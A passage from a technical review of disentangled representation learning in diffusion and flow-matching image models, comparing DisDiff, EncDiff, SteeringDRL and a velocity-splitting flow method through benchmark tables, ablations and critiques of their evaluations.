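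The pixel's redness is the product of the lamp and the red paint, so it is not such a sum. If all four combinations of lamp and paint are equally common, the closest sum gives a redness of 0.75 instead of 1 when both are present, and 0.25 instead of 0 when only one is. Colour and shape interact similarly, because the shape determines which pixels should have the object's colour, but the colour field does not receive the shape code.

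As the noise falls, the outline of the object appears in x, and the colour field can use it to find the right pixels. This may be how DisDiff draws coloured shapes. It also affects attribution, because the colour field's share of the total correction depends on the shape through x, even though the fields' shares always add up to the total. Changing only the shape code would therefore change the colour field's output at later steps.

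### Disentanglement scores and the ablation

Most of DisDiff's scores were the best available in 2023. Yang and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the table shows the averages. DisCo, like GANSpace, searches for directions in a pretrained generator, but it uses contrastive learning.

| Method | FactorVAE score, Cars3D | FactorVAE score, Shapes3D | FactorVAE score, MPI3D | DCI, Cars3D | DCI, Shapes3D | DCI, MPI3D |
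|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.906 | 0.840 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.611 | 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |
| GANSpace | 0.932 | 0.788 | 0.465 | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.229 |
| DisCo | 0.855 | 0.877 | 0.371 | 0.271 | 0.708 | 0.292 |
| DisDiff | 0.976 | 0.902 | 0.617 | 0.232 | 0.723 | 0.337 |

The clearest gain is on MPI3D, where the FactorVAE score rose from 0.465 to 0.617. On Shapes3D the lead over DisCo is smaller than the variation between runs, and on Cars3D DisCo has the higher DCI. A DCI of 0.337 on MPI3D is also low enough to allow a lot of leakage between factors. Later methods have scored much higher on Shapes3D and MPI3D.

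An ablation on Shapes3D shows which parts of the method matter:

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, ten codes | 0.902 | 0.723 |
| Six codes | 0.865 | 0.654 |
| Diffusion on pixels instead of compressed images | 0.783 | 0.655 |
| No invariant loss | 0.782 | 0.538 |
| No variant loss | 0.810 | 0.620 |
| No disentangling loss | 0.653 | 0.414 |
| Disentangling loss with a constant weight | 0.679 | 0.426 |
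| Disentangling loss also trains the encoder | 0.324 | 0.026 |

Without the disentangling loss, DisDiff barely improves on PDAE, which scored 0.651 and 0.370 on the same measures. Giving each code its own field therefore seems to do little by itself to separate the factors, and most of the improvement seems to come from adding the loss.

The weighting of the loss matters almost as much as the loss itself. DisDiff multiplies the loss by the squared difference between the two estimated images, so it counts most at noise levels where field c changes the image a lot. With a constant weight, nearly all the benefit disappears. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. They steered a model of handwritten digits towards a chosen digit during only part of the denoising, and this worked only at intermediate noise levels. At other levels a field may have little influence over its factor, so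 a loss that weights all noise levels equally could mostly add interference.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the disentangling loss trained both the encoder and the decoder, and the separation collapsed. In the full method, this loss trains only the decoder, and the encoder learns from reconstruction alone. Yang and colleagues suspect that the loss interfered with the encoder's training and prevented reconstruction. Another possible reason is that the loss uses the encoder to measure changes in the images, so training the encoder on it can lower the loss by altering the measurement rather than the images.

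They also tried feeding the code to the decoder through cross-attention, in which each location in the image assigns weights to the available codes. The scores fell to 0.824 and 0.591. DisDiff processes one code at a time, so that code always gets a weight of 1. EncDiff, a later method, gives the network all its codes at once.

The ablation includes no reconstruction errors or FID, so it shows how much separation the disentangling loss adds but not how much it reduces image quality.

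### Swapping codes and using one alone

Yang and colleagues also test control with images. In one test, they swap a single code between two images and generate with all the fields switched on. On Shapes3D, they show swaps of orientation, wall colour, floor colour, object colour and object shape. On CelebA, the swaps change bangs, skin, smile and hair.

*Partial conditioning* switches on a single field, and the frozen model determines everything else. If the code specifies a red wall, the images should all have red walls but vary in every other way. Few earlier methods could do this. An ordinary VAE decoder needs a value for every latent variable, although the unspecified ones can be drawn from the prior.

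Success at swapping is weak evidence that partial conditioning works. A swap uses the sum of the fields, which the reconstruction loss trains directly, while partial conditioning uses one field alone. The paint example suggests that a single field will leak even if the sum is perfect.

A convincing image shows that a code can control a factor in at least one case, but not how often the control fails. Even if ten randomly chosen swaps all worked, a failure rate of 25 per cent would still be plausible, because at that rate ten swaps in a row would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Published examples are weaker evidence still, because they are usually not chosen at random. For partial conditioning, the other factors should also appear as often as they do in the data, and a few images are not enough to detect a moderate imbalance.

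Such images are weak evidence, as the results on Cars3D show. Yang and colleagues label three of DisDiff's codes on that dataset as azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle), grey and car colour. But in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024) show DisDiff swaps on the same dataset and conclude that it failed to capture colour, azimuth or shape. The two papers share a first author. Different training runs might explain the disagreement, but neither paper gives an error rate that would resolve it.

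Error rates would have been easy to measure on Shapes3D, which contains the correct image for every combination of factors. One could have swapped a code thousands of times and counted how often the chosen factor changed and the others did not.

For larger photographs of faces, DisDiff needed a different design, which drops the reconstruction loss and learns directions inside the frozen network. With one random seed, the directions included pose, jaw, bangs and long hair. With another, three of the five directions shown involved pose, and one was labelled "Gender & Pose". This is leakage by the paper's own description. The difference between the seeds suggests that the factors DisDiff finds in real photographs depend on chance, as they do for VAEs.

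### What the frozen model fills in

Good samples do not show that DisDiff's codes are complete. If every field were zero, DisDiff would still generate good images, because the steered score would equal the frozen model's score. When the codes omit a factor, the frozen model samples a plausible value for it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an unconditional model had an FID of 5.94 on CelebA without codes, and adding PDAE only improved it to 5.19.

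The swaps on MPI3D suggest that DisDiff's codes leave out some factors. Yang and colleagues label three codes as object colour, object shape and background colour, and three more as holding nothing. They label no code as object size, camera height or either axis, though all of these vary in MPI3D. Their Shapes3D labels also omit object size. Other codes may hold some of these factors, but the images would look just as realistic if none did.

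Even an accurate reconstruction may depend little on the codes, because the starting noise recovered by running the sampler backwards also holds a great deal of detail. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 30,000 faces with and without this noise. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 when they are identical.

| Starting point | Numbers stored per face | SSIM | LPIPS | Squared error |
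|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDAE's code, random noise | 512 | 0.689 | 0.098 | 0.005 |
| Recovered noise, no code | 49,152 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| PDAE's code and recovered noise | 49,664 | 0.994 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

The recovered noise alone gave a closer reconstruction than the code alone. Using both gave a squared error about 130 times lower than using the code with random noise. *InfoDiffusion* (2023) trains a diffusion model with a code that keeps as much information as possible about the image, but changing the noise while the code stayed fixed still altered the background and hairstyle. When an edit reuses the recovered noise, the noise may therefore preserve the unchanged features without any code containing information about them.

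Good reconstruction is also weak evidence of separation, since *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* found that training runs with similar reconstruction quality can differ widely in disentanglement.

### The cost in image quality

DisDiff's appendix gives reconstruction errors only for the full method. Yang, Lan and colleagues reprint them and identify the dataset as Shapes3D. Diff-AE, the third model in the comparison, trains an encoder and a diffusion decoder together.

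| Method | SSIM | LPIPS | Squared error | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDAE | 0.983 | 0.0033 | 0.00050 | 0.370 |
| Diff-AE | 0.990 | 0.0015 | 0.00008 | 0.065 |
| DisDiff | 0.948 | 0.0006 | 0.00010 | 0.723 |

Of the three methods, DisDiff has the best LPIPS and the worst SSIM. Its squared error is about a fifth of PDAE's but 21 per cent higher than Diff-AE's. Yang and colleagues conclude that separating the factors did not lower quality significantly, and they credit the pretrained model. The figures are compatible with that, but they compare different methods rather than one method with and without the disentangling loss. Yang and colleagues also do not specify in the appendix whether the reconstructions began from random or recovered noise, a choice that made a very large difference for PDAE.

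The separation more clearly increases computing time because the decoder has to run once per code at each step. Yang, Lan and colleagues measured 35.3 seconds per image for DisDiff and 31.0 for Diff-AE.

On CelebA, the comparison uses TAD and FID:

| Method | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.088 | 99.8 |
| InfoVAE | 0.000 | 77.8 |
| Diff-AE | 0.155 | 22.7 |
| InfoDiffusion | 0.299 | 23.6 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 | 18.2 |

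DisDiff and InfoDiffusion separate the attributes about equally well. Their TAD scores differ by 0.006, which is within the variation between repeated measurements. Both do far better than PDAE, which scored 0.009 in the InfoDiffusion paper's tests. But NashAE, which is not a generative model, had already reached 0.543.

DisDiff's lead in FID is larger, although InfoDiffusion's FID improves to 22.3 when its codes come from a learned distribution instead of the fixed prior. DisDiff's FID of 18.2 is also hard to interpret because DisDiff has no distribution from which to draw new codes, and Yang and colleagues do not say where the codes for these samples came from. If they came from real photographs, the figure partly measures reconstruction, whereas InfoDiffusion's codes were sampled from a distribution. If the samples used few codes or none, the figure mostly measures the frozen model.

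## EncDiff and its training runs: equal image quality, unequal separation

DisDiff needed extra losses to separate its codes. EncDiff, which Yang, Lan and colleagues published a year later, has no such loss and scores higher on most measures. It trains an encoder and a diffusion model together on a single task, predicting the noise in a noisy image. A later study trained this kind of model many times, which allows a more direct test of whether separation reduces image quality.

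### Reading factor tokens by cross-attention

EncDiff's encoder turns an image into N numbers, 20 by default. A separate small network then turns each number into a factor token, a vector of 32 numbers.

The tokens enter the denoising network through *cross-attention*, which text-to-image models use to read the words of a prompt. At each location in the image, the network computes a *query* vector q from its current features. From each token i it computes a *key* k_i and a *value* v_i. The weight of token i at that location is

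a_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors, and the location receives the sum a_1 v_1 + ... + a_N v_N. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A location on the wall can therefore draw mostly on the token for wall colour, while a location on the floor draws on another token. A map of a_i over all locations shows where the network uses token i.

Each token's share of this sum depends on the other tokens, so the sum is not a truly additive attribution. Suppose two tokens have scores (q·k/√d) of 2 and 0 at some location, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If we replace the first token with one that scores 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The second token's share more than doubles, although the token itself hasn't changed. Swapping the token for one factor can therefore change how much the network uses another factor, even if each token holds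 exactly one.

### Why the factors might separate without an extra loss

Yang, Lan and colleagues took the idea from text-to-image models. The words of a prompt are already separate concepts, and their attention maps tend to cover the matching parts of the picture. A network that processes separate words well might also lead an encoder to produce separate tokens.

The EncDiff paper's other explanation is an information bottleneck. They take the distribution of the slightly cleaner image that a denoising step should produce and measure its KL divergence from pure noise. This divergence is small at the start of sampling and grows as the noise falls. They compare this to a VAE method that gradually lets more information into the code during training, so that different factors can enter at different stages.

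The argument has a gap, because this divergence describes the noisy images and not the tokens. To extend the limit to the tokens, the paper proves that KL divergence stays the same when one variable is a function of the other. The proof uses a change of variables, which requires the function to be invertible. No invertible function links a noisy image to the tokens, because the image also depends on random noise and has far more than 20 dimensions. A weaker version of the argument still seems plausible. The tokens add little when there is little noise, since the noisy image already shows almost everything, but they have to supply even the coarse structure when there is a lot of noise. Different factors may therefore matter most at different noise levels.

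### What the ablations show

Yang, Lan and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one part of EncDiff at a time. These are their results on Shapes3D:

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 20 tokens | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Ordinary decoder instead of diffusion | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Code rescales the features, no cross-attention | 0.911 | 0.637 |
| Encoder outputs 20 vectors instead of 20 numbers | 0.999 | 0.900 |
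| Diffusion on pixels instead of compressed images | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Ten tokens | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| Five tokens | 0.605 | 0.536 |

Removing diffusion reduced the separation of factors the most. The ordinary decoder that replaced it still used cross-attention, but it started from a fixed learned array and produced the image in one pass, so all its information about a particular image came from the tokens. Forcing all the information through the tokens is therefore not enough to separate the factors. The results on MPI3D followed the same order, with a DCI of 0.685 for the full method, 0.268 without cross-attention and 0.143 without diffusion.

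Five tokens are too few for the six factors of Shapes3D, which explains the last row. The gain from ten tokens to 20 is harder to interpret, because Joshi and colleagues found that extra latents can raise the DCI of a code that mixes its factors. Adding penalties that encourage sparse or orthogonal tokens barely changed the score.

The ablations don't include reconstruction errors, so they can't show how separation affected reconstruction quality. For the full method, Yang, Lan and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.9997 and an LPIPS of 0.0003 on Shapes3D, both better than those of PDAE, Diff-AE and DisDiff. Its squared error of 0.000096 was slightly lower than DisDiff's but higher than Diff-AE's 0.000082. On CelebA, EncDiff beat DisDiff on both separation (a TAD of 0.638 against 0.305) and image quality (an FID of 14.8 against 18.2). It was also about three times as fast, at 11.8 seconds per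 image. But the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that separation itself didn't reduce image quality.

### Twenty-five runs of one model

*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, a July 2026 study by Rasal, Kori and colleagues, is a better test because it compares training runs of the same model. They trained a small version of EncDiff on Shapes3D 25 times, once for each combination of five random initialisations and five random sequences of noise levels. The model had ten tokens and a denoising network with 3 million parameters, and each run processed 3 million images.

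The EncDiff runs were regularly evaluated during training on LPIPS, DCI, the FactorVAE score and MIG, the mutual information gap. For each factor, MIG is the difference between how much information the two most informative latents carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy. A higher MIG is better.

The runs ended with similar reconstruction quality but followed two patterns. In what Rasal and colleagues call the *reconstruction regime*, reconstruction improved quickly and was close to its best after 576,000 images, when the factors were still poorly separated. In the *disentanglement regime*, reconstruction and separation both improved gradually, and the factors ended up better separated.

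To check the grouping, they calculated how much further separation had progressed than reconstruction early in each run. They then fitted one to five bell curves to the 25 results. Two curves scored best on a criterion that penalises extra curves, but only modestly better than one. This fit put 13 runs in the reconstruction group and 12 in the other. A different weighting of the loss gave groups of 9 and 16. Repeating the fit 100 times always produced the same groups, but this shows only that the fit is stable, and another 25 runs might divide differently.

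Early separation partly predicted final separation. DCI after 576,000 images had a correlation of 0.66 with final DCI, so it accounted for about 44 per cent of the variance. Rasal and colleagues found no strong evidence that either the initialisation or the sequence of noise levels determined early separation. Chance also had a large effect on VAEs, but in EncDiff much of its effect seems to come early in training.

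The two groups were less distinct when the image autoencoder was trained five times as long. A single bell curve then fitted best, but final DCI still ranged from 0.634 to 0.951. The wide range is therefore a more robust finding than the division into two groups.

Rasal and colleagues also compared attention maps from the two regimes at the same layer and noise level. In the disentanglement regime, several maps concentrated on particular regions, and together they matched all the known factors. In the reconstruction regime, the maps were diffuse and matched the factors less consistently, although the images were just as good. This suggests that the scores reflect a real difference in how the network uses its tokens, but a few maps can't show how reliable it is.

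### A path around the tokens

If the tokens mix the factors, the pressure to separate them may be weak because the network can avoid relying on the tokens. Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* that a VAE's decoder receives only the code, whereas a diffusion model also receives the noisy image. A diffusion model can learn without any tokens, so it may make little use of them early in training, when they are still unstable.

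The structure of the denoising network makes this easier. It is a *U-Net*, whose first half shrinks the noisy image in stages and whose second half enlarges it again. *Skip connections* copy features from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second. If a cube's outline is visible through the noise, the network can pass it along a skip connection, and the token for shape adds little. This is a form of leakage in which information about a factor reaches the output without going through that factor's token.

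Jun and colleagues proposed *Skip Dropout*, which randomly blanks some of the skip features during training. On MPI3D it raised DCI from 0.586 to 0.615. They also pulled each token towards the centre of its cluster, so that values such as red and blue become clearly distinct. Using both gave a DCI of 0.627 and raised the FactorVAE score from 0.856 to 0.930. On CelebA, the combined method improved on EncDiff in TAD (0.954) and FID (12.0).

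Rasal and colleagues went further and replaced all the skip features with zeros. They used EncDiff's larger U-Net with ten tokens and trained each version on Shapes3D with ten random seeds. Most versions also used a new loss weight, 1/(1 + e^λ), where λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. This weight is near 1 for very noisy images and near 0 for almost clean ones, where the tokens matter least. Some also used a noise curriculum, which limits the noise levels at the start of training.

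| Version | LPIPS | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncDiff | 0.0025 | 0.828 | 0.218 |
| New weighting | 0.0020 | 0.932 | 0.399 |
| New weighting and curriculum | 0.0020 | 0.853 | 0.299 |
| New weighting, no skip features | 0.1573 | 0.905 | 0.439 |
| New weighting and curriculum, no skip features | 0.2029 | 0.942 | 0.548 |
| New weighting, Skip Dropout | 0.0030 | 0.892 | 0.408 |

Removing the skip features and adding the new weighting raised EncDiff's DCI from 0.828 to 0.905 but made LPIPS about 63 times worse. The weighting alone raised DCI to 0.932. With the weighting held constant, removing the skip features improved only MIG, and the small drop in DCI was within the variation between seeds. When both versions used the curriculum, removing the skip features raised DCI from 0.853 to 0.942. The evidence that skip connections hinder separation is therefore weaker than the comparison with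 plain EncDiff suggests, and it depends on the rest of the training.

The sharp loss of reconstruction quality may have another cause. The network has to predict noise that is random at every location. Without skip connections, all of this noise has to pass through the smallest layers of the U-Net, which may lack the capacity to represent it. Reconstruction could then suffer even if the tokens held every factor perfectly.

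### Narrowing the path

SteeringDRL, the method that Rasal and colleagues propose, restricts the skip connections without removing them. An ordinary U-Net places the skip features alongside the main ones. SteeringDRL multiplies them by a gate and adds them:

main features + log(1 + e^ξ) × skip features

The parameter ξ starts strongly negative, so the gate is almost closed, and the network learns how far to open it. Similar gates restrict the connections that bypass cross-attention within each block.

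In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) used a related idea to separate abstract structure from fine detail. They removed the bypasses inside the encoder blocks of a diffusion transformer, and combined features from several depths to give the decoder the detail it needed. FID on ImageNet improved, which suggests that an image model can lose some of its bypasses without losing quality if the decoder gets fine detail another way.

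SteeringDRL also uses the noise curriculum. At first λ lies between 0 and 10, and the range widens to between -5 and 12 over 32,000 training steps. At λ = 0 the signal and the noise are equally strong, so none of the early training images are mostly noise. The aim is to slow down reconstruction and give the factors time to separate.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the small model, leaving out heavy noise made LPIPS after 320,000 images about five times worse (0.172 instead of 0.035), but it also lowered DCI (0.508 instead of 0.614). By the end of training, DCI differences between noise ranges were mostly smaller than the variation between seeds. In an ordinary U-Net with the new weighting, the curriculum lowered DCI from 0.932 to 0.853.

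Even with the gates in place, DCI scores ranged from 0.834 to 0.926 across six curricula. Starting with a range of 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 10 adds only some almost clean images, yet it gave the lowest score. Rasal and colleagues chose the curriculum with the best average separation on the same dataset, so its result is probably slightly better than it would be in a fresh test. This choice also required labelled factors. They acknowledge that new data may need new tuning, and suggest that a reliable measure without labels would help.

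### Results with matched models

For their main comparison, Rasal and colleagues gave EncDiff and SteeringDRL U-Nets of the same capacity and trained both on the same number of images. The table shows averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations for DCI:

| Dataset | Tokens | DCI, EncDiff | DCI, SteeringDRL | FactorVAE score, EncDiff | FactorVAE score, SteeringDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
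| Shapes3D | 10 | 0.828 ± 0.099 | 0.926 ± 0.043 | 0.921 | 0.991 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 0.916 ± 0.041 | 0.954 ± 0.030 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Cars3D | 10 | 0.208 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.112 | 0.714 | 0.987 |
| Cars3D | 20 | 0.258 ± 0.024 | 0.624 ± 0.071 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| MPI3D | 10 | 0.627 ± 0.050 | 0.602 ± 0.039 | 0.805 | 0.800 |
| MPI3D | 20 | 0.670 ± 0.034 | 0.690 ± 0.031 | 0.899 | 0.870 |

The largest improvement was on Cars3D, where EncDiff spread the type of car over several latents and SteeringDRL isolated it better. On MPI3D, neither method was consistently better. On Shapes3D, reconstruction improved along with separation, with LPIPS falling from 0.0025 to about 0.0005.

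The new weighting alone reached an average of 0.932 on Shapes3D, so the gates and the curriculum don't account for all of the improvement. The full method gives more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.043 compared with 0.077 for the weighting alone. It also uses a deeper encoder than EncDiff, which may have contributed to the gains.

Rasal and colleagues also tested SteeringDRL on ClevrTex, a set of rendered scenes with heavily textured objects. Here each factor is a whole object, and the tokens are *slots* that compete to represent parts of the scene. Compared with SlotDiffusion, an earlier diffusion model with slots, SteeringDRL improved LPIPS from 0.167 to 0.157, raised the average overlap between predicted and true object outlines from 56 to 68 per cent, and lowered FID from 42.95 to 26.67. They measured FID on scenes composed by shuffling slots between images, so it reflects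 how well the model recombines objects and is closer to a test of control than an ordinary FID. With a smaller encoder, FID fell only from 47.84 to 44.01.

### Training on mixed codes

SteeringDRL encourages separation indirectly, through the network's design and the order of training. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, train for recombination directly. They encode two images, combine some of the codes from one with the remaining codes from the other, and decode the mixture. One loss uses a frozen diffusion model to measure how realistic the result looks. Another encodes the result again and checks that its code is closer to the mixed code than to those of other images. Both losses train only the encoder, so the decoder can't learn to make bad mixtures look good. On Shapes3D, reconstruction alone gave a DCI of 0.175, and adding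 both losses raised it to 0.887, although the average over ten seeds was 0.837. The method doesn't require the factors to be independent, and weak correlations between them lowered DCI only slightly. But it assumes that every combination of factors is possible. If the training photographs include no men wearing lipstick, the realism loss may penalise a correct mixture. The ablation measures only separation, so it doesn't show whether the extra losses make reconstruction worse.

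### No fixed exchange rate

The 25 repeated runs had similar reconstruction quality, and all six curricula had an LPIPS of about 0.0005 despite their different DCI scores. Better separation therefore does not always come with worse reconstruction, even though one setting influences both in a β-VAE.

This can happen because mixed and separate codes can carry the same information, as in the earlier example of rotated codes. A model can therefore have low reconstruction error whether or not its codes separate the factors.

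However, Shapes3D is an easy case. Six factors determine each image completely, so ten numbers are enough to describe it, and perfect separation is compatible with perfect reconstruction. Ten or 20 numbers can't record every detail of a photograph, so a model has to lose some of the detail or invent it. On ClevrTex, SteeringDRL's LPIPS was 0.157, about 300 times higher than on Shapes3D. It still improved on SlotDiffusion in both separation and image quality there, so SlotDiffusion had not reached the limit of what is possible, but a limit may still exist.

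### What a frozen autoencoder can hide

EncDiff and SteeringDRL, like DisDiff, normally run diffusion on images compressed by a frozen autoencoder, so their reconstruction figures also depend on a component unrelated to the factors. Even if the diffusion model recovered the compressed image perfectly, the final image would still contain the autoencoder's errors.

The autoencoder's error can make the loss of quality from separating factors look small. Suppose the autoencoder alone has a squared error of 100 units. A diffusion model with mixed factors adds 1 unit, and one with separate factors adds 5. If these errors are unrelated to the autoencoder's, they add up to totals of 101 and 105. The totals differ by only about 4 per cent, although separation has made the diffusion model's own error five times as large. Calculating that increase requires the autoencoder's error on its own, which can't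 be worked out by comparing total errors.

Rasal and colleagues showed how much the autoencoder matters by training it for either 30,000 or 150,000 steps and then training the same small diffusion model on top. With the full range of noise, the better autoencoder reduced average LPIPS from 0.0177 to 0.0017, while DCI barely changed (0.750 and 0.744). The 0.0177 average varied a lot between seeds, but LPIPS fell by at least two thirds in five of the six noise ranges tested. In the same five, MIG fell by 31 to 40 per cent. Rasal and colleagues suggest that a better autoencoder stores more fine detail in the compressed image, which makes reconstruction easier and reduces the pressure to organise information in the tokens. Comparing methods that use different autoencoders could therefore suggest a trade-off that the methods themselves did not cause.

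Research on autoencoders for image generation has found similar effects, which arise before anyone tries to separate the factors. *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) reports that artefacts from the autoencoder carry over into the images of a generative model trained on it. *Denoising Vision Transformer Autoencoder with Spectral Self-Regularization* (2025) reports that larger compressed codes improve reconstruction but worsen the FID of generated images. *RPiAE* (2026) finds that freezing an encoder taken from an image-recognition model preserves its meaningful structure but reduces reconstruction fidelity, which harms editing.

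*SSDD* (2025) notes that common autoencoders include LPIPS in their training loss, as does the one in SteeringDRL. A low LPIPS may therefore partly reflect what the autoencoder learned to minimise. *SSDD* also describes a basic trade-off under strong compression between staying close to the original and looking realistic, so no single score can describe the loss of quality.

Running diffusion directly on pixels would remove the ceiling. EncDiff separated the factors of Shapes3D slightly better that way, with a DCI of 0.981, but Yang, Lan and colleagues give no reconstruction error for that version. The problem is most visible with real photographs, such as the everyday scenes in PascalVOC. On that dataset, SteeringDRL found objects better than SlotDiffusion and had better reconstruction scores, but Rasal and colleagues describe SteeringDRL's images as poor and not comparable to those of larger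 models with better autoencoders.

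## Flow matching with the velocity shared out among factors

EncDiff's tokens often separated the factors, although its training loss didn't require it. Chi and colleagues keep EncDiff's image encoder and cross-attention, replace diffusion with flow matching, and add a penalty intended to give each token its own share of the velocity. In their comparisons, this method had the highest average disentanglement scores and the lowest FID on CelebA. But the penalty, as defined in their equations, separates regions of the image, and several factors can occupy the same region.

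### Dividing the velocity

A frozen autoencoder compresses each training image into a code z_1, and the encoder turns the same image into N tokens. The network receives the tokens, the partly noisy code z_t and the time t, and learns to output the velocity z_1 - z_0.

Chi and colleagues argue that this loss constrains only the total velocity. If the correct velocity at some location is 2, two tokens could contribute 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and -3, and the loss would be the same. Several tokens may therefore carry the same information, which makes attribution ambiguous and weakens control. For example, if two tokens both hold the wall colour, replacing one may not change the colour.

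Their remedy is a second attention step at the end of the network. At each location p, the network compares its final features with every token and computes a mask m_i(p) for token i. The masks are positive and sum to 1 at each location. Token i's component of the velocity is

v_i(p) = m_i(p) v(p)

so the components add up to v exactly. Training then flattens each component into one long vector and adds a penalty, which is the average over all pairs of tokens of

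(v_i · v_j)² / (|v_i|² |v_j|²)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two components. It is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are orthogonal. The penalty has a weight of 0.01 in the total loss.

### The penalty divides the image by place

Both components are multiples of the same velocity, so their product is

v_i · v_j = Σ_p m_i(p) m_j(p) |v(p)|²

No term in this sum can be negative, so the terms cannot cancel. The penalty for a pair is zero only if the two masks never overlap, except where the velocity is zero. Suppose an image has two locations with equal speed:

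| Masks of token 1 at the two locations | Masks of token 2 at the two locations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.048 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

At any one location, every component is the same velocity multiplied by a positive number, so all the components point the same way. Two components can therefore differ only in where they are large, although Chi and colleagues write that the penalty encourages factors to "capture distinct transport directions".

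This suits the walls and floor of Shapes3D, which occupy different parts of the picture, but not the object's colour and shape, which affect the same pixels. The masks could give the object's outline to the shape token and its interior to the colour token, but changing the colour also changes the pixels along the outline. The two tokens also can't use different channels at one location, as yellow and blue objects could in the CLEVR experiments, because a mask applies the same weight to every channel.

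Shrinking a token's component also doesn't avoid the penalty, because a cosine ignores length. Suppose one token covers the left half of the image, another covers the right half, and a spare token has a mask of 0.001 everywhere. The spare token contributes almost nothing to the velocity, yet its squared cosine with each of the others is about 0.5. A small constant in the denominator removes this effect only for extremely small components. The penalty is therefore lower when even an unneeded token has its own region.

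### Nothing ties a mask to the right factor

The masks sum to 1, so the total velocity is the same whatever their values. Chi and colleagues present this as an advantage because dividing the velocity doesn't change the flow-matching loss. It also means the loss provides no information about which token should have which region, so the two matrices that turn features and tokens into masks learn only from the penalty.

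If the wall token and the floor token exchanged masks, neither the flow-matching loss nor the penalty would change, although the attribution would be wrong. A chessboard pattern with the black squares assigned to one token and the white squares to another would have a penalty of zero. A low penalty therefore does not show that the masks correspond to factors. To show that, one would have to compare each mask with the region that changes when its factor changes.

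The penalty may still help the encoder. Two identical tokens would have identical masks and receive the maximum penalty of 1, so training discourages the duplication that Chi and colleagues worry about. The penalty does not rule out mixing, since two tokens could each combine wall colour and floor colour in different proportions and still have different masks.

### Shares and effects

The components are an additive attribution by construction, but three small examples show that they provide little information about a factor's effect. In each example, a single number represents the code at one location.

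The velocity includes the removal of the starting noise, which no factor caused, and the masks divide that part among the tokens too. A token's share can therefore change sign when only the noise changes. Suppose the correct code for a red wall is 1, the network predicts the velocity exactly, and the wall token has a mask of 0.9. If the starting noise is -1, the velocity is 2 and the token's share is 1.8. If the starting noise is 3, the velocity is -2 and the share is -1.8, although the token, its mask and the finished wall are the same.

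Second, every component depends on all the tokens, because the total velocity does. Suppose that at a location on the object, the shape token has a mask of 0.9, the colour token has a mask of 0.1, and the total velocity is 2. If we replace only the colour token and the velocity becomes -1, the shape token's component falls from 1.8 to -0.9, even if the masks stay the same. The division assigns 2.7 of the total change of 3 to shape, although only colour changed.

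Third, removing a component does not remove its factor. Suppose we delete the component of a token with mask m and the velocity is otherwise constant. The location then ends at

z_0 + (1 - m)(z_1 - z_0) = m z_0 + (1 - m) z_1

With m = 0.9, the result is nine-tenths noise. A real network would recompute the velocity along the way, but from a noisier code than it was trained on. When a field in DisDiff is switched off, the frozen model instead supplies a plausible value for the missing factor. Zero also has a clear meaning for the score differences in the sum rule. Each difference compares a model that has a label with one that does not, so zero means the label doesn't change the score. When those differences are orthogonal, which is one of the conditions for combining objects correctly, each factor acts on its own part of the image, but orthogonal velocity components don't guarantee this.

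Interventional attribution doesn't require the masks. Chi and colleagues show an example by swapping tokens on Shapes3D and MPI3D. They provide evidence of control but don't report a success rate.

The swapped images are also evidence about the tokens, not the divided velocity. The sampler follows the total velocity, so deleting the masks after training would leave every swapped image unchanged. To show that the penalty improved control, one would need the same swaps from a model trained without it.

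### Benchmark scores

The table compares the method with four diffusion models. FDAE divides an image into groups of content and masks. DyGA, by Jun and colleagues, combines Skip Dropout with pulling tokens towards cluster centres.

| Method | Cars3D, FactorVAE score | Cars3D, DCI-D | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI-D | MPI3D, FactorVAE score | MPI3D, DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
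| DisDiff | 0.976 | 0.232 | 0.902 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| FDAE | 0.918 | 0.232 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.779 | 0.528 |
| EncDiff | 0.773 | 0.279 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| DyGA | 0.941 | 0.414 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Flow matching with the penalty | 0.980 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

The new method is first or tied for first in every column, but most of the leads are small. On MPI3D, its DCI-D is 0.025 above EncDiff's, with standard deviations of 0.022 and 0.044. On Shapes3D, the lead is 0.008, with standard deviations of about 0.03. Only its DCI-D on Cars3D is clearly higher than every other method's in the table.

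SteeringDRL, which is not in this comparison, scored higher than the new method on Cars3D with the same number of tokens, and its DCI-D on MPI3D was close to the new method's. These results suggest that dividing the velocity isn't necessary for scores at this level, but they don't establish a ranking because the two methods were trained under different conditions.

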